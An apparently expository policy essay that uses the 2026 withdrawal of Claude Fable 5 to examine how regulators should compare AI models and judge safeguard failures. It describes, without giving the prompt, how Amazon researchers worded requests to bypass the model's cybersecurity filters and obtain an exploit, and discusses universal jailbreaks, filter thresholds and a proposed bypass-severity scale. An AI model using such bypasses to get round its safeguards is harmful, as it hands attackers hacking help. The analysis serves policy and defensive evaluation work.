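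An average score can also obscure the effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when it counted the older model's answers, and 74.92% when it treated refusals as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the same change reduced the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, a difference that a chemist would notice but most office workers would not.

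A name on a leaderboard does not fully identify the system tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. On a test with many questions about those subjects, the same model could easily rank very differently under the two names.

### What a comparison has to report

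Before a regulator restricts a model because it did worse than others, it should have a report that includes:

- the limit that the regulator set in advance, and the model's own failure rate next to it
- the exact version of each model, with its safeguards, tools, instructions and time limits
- the number of tasks and attempts, and whether all the models faced the same tasks
- failures for each type of task, so that the regulator can apply the mix found in real use
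- confidence intervals for the differences between models and for any ranks, allowing for the number of models compared
- how the evaluator scored refusals, rerouted requests and timeouts, and how the results change under other rules
- every version that the developer tested, including those with unpublished results
- any signs that a model had memorised answers or suspected a test
- the harm that each type of failure would cause in the use under review

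A regulator can fill some gaps in reported results itself. If it has the number of tasks and failures, it can quickly calculate an approximate confidence interval. If it has the results for each task, it can recalculate the score with a different mix of tasks or a different treatment of refusals. But it can't tell from a finished table how many unsuccessful versions the developer left out, or whether the model was trained on the test questions. If that information is missing, the regulator should commission a new independent test with unpublished questions.

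## Deciding whether to restrict one model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed controls that led the company to withdraw the model worldwide. Officials said people could bypass its safeguards and access dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic responded mainly by comparing Fable 5 with models already on the market.

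### The release and the withdrawal

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its model Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June, the company released Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive use and Fable 5 to the general public. Both have the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity.

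That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to word requests that got past a safeguard. Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass on 11 June. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including other companies' models.

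The next day, officials asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

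On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after almost 19 days away. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, but restricting it to a few known users was also a safeguard, which Fable 5 didn't have.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule about exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

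David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account on 13 June. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the bypass, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He also said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

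Sacks's argument works only if the bypass gave access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous, and a bypass can get past some safeguards without giving access to those abilities.

An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats, because none exceeded the bar set by Mythos. The official said any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This is a capability threshold, though the official didn't say how to measure it.

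The government may have had other motives. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a group linked to China had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass. If the suspicion was correct, it was a reason to check who had access to Mythos, and had little to do with Fable 5's filters. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, but Sacks said this was unrelated. Outsiders can't determine the government's motives, but if it had published a standard, they could check whether it treated Anthropic like other companies.

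### Anthropic's reasons and the outside assessments

Anthropic set out its case on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and added test results on 30 June. It made four main points:

- Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.
- All eight of the other models it tested could reproduce the one exploit.
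- Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.
- Applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic about the bypass. One was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software normally ask.

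Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They wrote that the results "can be replicated on GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and even Chinese models", as DIGIT reported. Many signatories wanted to use such models for defence, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they would also be among the first to suffer if Fable 5 helped criminals, so their letter is still useful evidence.

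The best-placed independent assessor is CAISI, the government centre that tested DeepSeek. It is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it includes no figures.

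| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Weaker models found the same flaws | Anthropic's tests, supported by the open letter |
| All eight other models reproduced the exploit | Anthropic's account alone |
| The safeguards were better than any earlier model's | Anthropic's account alone, including its report of CAISI's view |
| The new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's account alone |
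| Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks and other officials |

Anthropic's account also changed a little. On 12 June it described the findings as a few minor flaws that were already known. It first mentioned the exploit on 30 June, when it called everything the bypass had unlocked "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But its July description of Fable 5's filters put developing exploits in a high-risk category that Anthropic means to block. Defenders do write exploits to check whether a flaw is real, so the two statements can be reconciled, but the bypass was somewhat more serious than Anthropic suggested in June.

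### What equal results on simple tasks show

If weaker models can do everything that Amazon got Fable 5 to do, withdrawing Fable 5 doesn't take those abilities away from attackers. This is the post-AI comparison that companies make with their rivals' models, and it holds only for misuse by people who know about the other models and can easily switch to them. That is probably true here, since GPT-5.5 is widely available and an American order can't withdraw Kimi K2.7.

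But the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Suppose a tester has 20 programs, each with one hidden flaw. A weaker model can find 15 of the flaws, and Fable 5 without its safeguards can find all 20. If the tester tries the bypass only on the 15 programs whose flaws the weaker model can find, the two models get the same results, and the tester doesn't learn whether the bypass also works on the five flaws that the weaker model can't find.

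Those five give some reason to worry, because two requests to review software can have the same wording even if one program has an obvious flaw and the other has a flaw that only a top expert would notice. A filter that misses the first request may therefore miss the second. Fable 5's filters also check the model's answers, which could catch a dangerous finding, but only if they recognised how unusual it was.

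Anthropic replies that it built in a safety margin, so the filters also block many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a filter scores each request's danger from 0 to 100. Harmful requests score above 70, but the filter blocks everything above 40. If a bypass lowers scores by 20 points, a request that would normally score 55 scores 35 and gets through, while one that would normally score 80 scores 60 and is still blocked. Anthropic says that every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June was minor in this sense. A universal jailbreak would lower the score of almost any request by enough to get it through.

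This explanation is plausible and testable. A tester could collect tasks that Fable 5 can complete with its safeguards off but no widely available model can, and try the bypass on them. If the bypass failed on all of 300 independent tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its success rate for such tasks. Anthropic says that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but does not say how many difficult tasks were tried.

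The results for weaker models also raise the question of how much risk those models pose. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used an older Claude model to take over a computer completely with ransomware. If older models can already help with attacks, Fable 5's marginal risk is smaller, but the total risk is larger than the focus on Mythos suggests. Jassy's concern about all frontier models was therefore reasonable, and the order did not address it.

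### Better safeguards and a standard that everyone fails

Fable 5 may well have had the best safeguards of any model, but its abilities were also more dangerous. Suppose an older model blocks 90% of dangerous requests and Fable 5 blocks 99%. Out of 1,000 such requests, the older model answers 100 and Fable 5 answers 10. If each answer from Fable 5 does 20 times as much harm as one from the older model, Fable 5 does twice as much harm in total.

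Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak has a similar limit. If testers spent 5,000 hours without finding one, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 1,700 hours. At that rate, a thousand equally skilled attackers working for two hours each would together have about a 70% chance of finding at least one. Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass about two days after the release. Anthropic never claimed that its safeguards were perfect, and it relies partly on monitoring to catch attackers who get through, which requires keeping customers' data for 30 days.

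Anthropic's warning that the government's standard would halt all releases concerns the standard's consequences and consistency, not whether Fable 5 was safe. If every model on the market were dangerous, a standard that stopped them all might be right. Anthropic has a stronger argument if the standard was that nobody may ever find a bypass. Every current model would fail that test, so failing it doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

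Officials could reply that they hold only the most capable models to this standard, and it is consistent to require stronger safeguards for models that could do more harm. But they would still have to show that the bypass gave access to the capabilities that justify the stricter standard. On the public evidence, it gave access to something that many other models provide without a bypass.

### An order without a published limit

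Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", according to NewsTimes (2026). The letter didn't set a failure rate for Anthropic to reach or a date for reviewing the decision. Herrera and Nolan mention press reports that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say is impossible for any current model.

The letter of 26 June was not much clearer. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to revise the list of approved organisations at any time. When the remaining controls ended four days later, he said on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according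 to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The government stated no limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether Fable 5 passed because of its new filter or would already have passed on 12 June.

The restriction also didn't fit its purpose well. It let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but stopped a Canadian hospital from using it to check its own software. A narrower order could have covered only cybersecurity requests, which Anthropic could have sent to an older model while it investigated. Anthropic might have avoided the order by proposing this itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

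It isn't clear that the government had the legal power to act as it did. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

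There is still a good argument for a short pause. On the evening of 12 June, officials had a report of a way to bypass the safeguards on a model that its own maker considered exceptionally dangerous without them. Suppose there was a 1% chance that criminals could use the bypass to do $20 billion of damage, and that a suspension would prevent all of it. The expected saving would be $200 million. If the suspension cost users $20 million a day, it would be worthwhile for up to ten days.

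If a few days of testing reduce the chance to one in 1,000, the expected saving falls to $20 million, which justifies only one more day of restriction. These figures are invented, but they show why an emergency restriction needs an early review date. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, and testing the bypass on difficult tasks needn't have taken more than a week.

### The new filter

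Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a filter to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the filter would stop a different one. Attackers can also keep trying until a request gets through, unless Anthropic notices them first.

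The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic hasn't given a rate, but even a small one would matter. Suppose one in 10,000 programming requests uses the technique, and the filter wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the others. In a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 that use the technique and about 10,000 harmless ones. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained after the return that the model had become more restrictive about programming and wouldn't answer basic biology questions. The rerouting also lowered the model's rank in BridgeMind's rerun.

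The filter's benefit may be small, because blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. If that is right, the filter mostly changes which model helps the user. It would do more good if the same technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 has, but Anthropic denies that it could.

### A scale for the severity of a bypass

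Anthropic argued that the dispute had arisen partly because companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a bypass is. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for this purpose, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An evaluator scores a bypass on four criteria:

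| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | Gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| **Breadth** | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| **Discoverability** | Takes months of specialist work to find | Is already public |

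The evaluator adds up the scores to get a provisional level, and may then raise it but not lower it. For example, they could raise it if the bypass had revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

The first criterion compares what a bypass gives attackers with what they could get elsewhere. If it gives them nothing more, the bypass is at level 0, and the evaluator doesn't score the other criteria. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been severe before anyone knew about the flaw, but today it would be at level 0 because every security scanner detects it.

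This makes sense for deciding which bypass to fix first. But as with other post-AI baselines, scores on this scale can fall while the danger grows. Suppose only one model can break into a certain kind of banking software, and somebody finds a bypass that unlocks this ability. The bypass gets a high score. If a rival company then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the score drops to zero, even though banks are in more danger.

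Stopping at the first criterion also creates a problem in cases like Amazon's. Researchers who try a new bypass only on simple tasks will find no capability gain, so the evaluator will never ask how broadly the bypass works. The draft would be better if it required researchers to try the bypass on the hardest relevant tasks before the first criterion is scored. Somebody would still have to decide what level justifies withdrawing a model.

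Anthropic also opened a channel for anyone to report a bypass of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises the channel for not requiring a confidentiality agreement and for letting researchers report the same bypass to other companies. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity. Most AI companies exclude bypass reports from their disclosure programmes.

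### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the executive order

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced three models in its GPT-5.6 series. At the government's request, it first offered them only to a small group of partners, about 20 approved customers according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the government then approved a wider release and that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began reaching the public on 9 July.

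| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status when the government acted** | On general release | With selected partners | Not yet released |
| **Form of the restriction** | Licence requirement | Licence requirement | Request to limit the release |
| **First access after that** | General public, 1 July | Approved organisations, from 26 June | About 20 customers, from 26 June |
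| **Limit published by the government** | None | None | None |

OpenAI did have its own limit, the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its safety framework, which Sol did not cross according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

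On one test of hacking ability, Sol did about as well as Mythos Preview, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. So the government's request is some evidence that it was applying its concern about Mythos-level models to other companies too. Limiting Sol before its release did less damage than withdrawing Fable 5, because no customer lost a tool they were already using.

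The government had a chance to do the same with Fable 5. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and they hadn't objected. Anthropic has since promised the government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials can test both before general release.

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June meant to organise such tests. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access to models above that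 threshold.

The order disclaims any power to create licensing requirements for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. Ten days later, Lutnick imposed a licence requirement under export law instead. Fable 5 came out during the 60-day period, so officials had to decide about it without an agreed threshold. OpenAI said it didn't want government-approved access to become the long-term norm, and both companies asked for a consistent process for every release.

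### A threshold that nobody outside can check

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government had since declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

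A secret threshold is better than none, because officials can at least apply the same limit to every company. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the head of the NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so no outsider is there to catch mistakes. There are also no established criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models independently, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners.

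The government could publish what kind of ability puts a model above the threshold, how often the model's safeguards may fail, and how a developer can get a restriction lifted, while keeping its test tasks secret. Secrecy about the tasks is reasonable because developers could train models on published tasks, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most. Mayer Brown suggests one existing route: a category in the export rules for newly controlled technology could give every developer the same technical limits. If such limits had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could have argued about whether Fable 5 met them.
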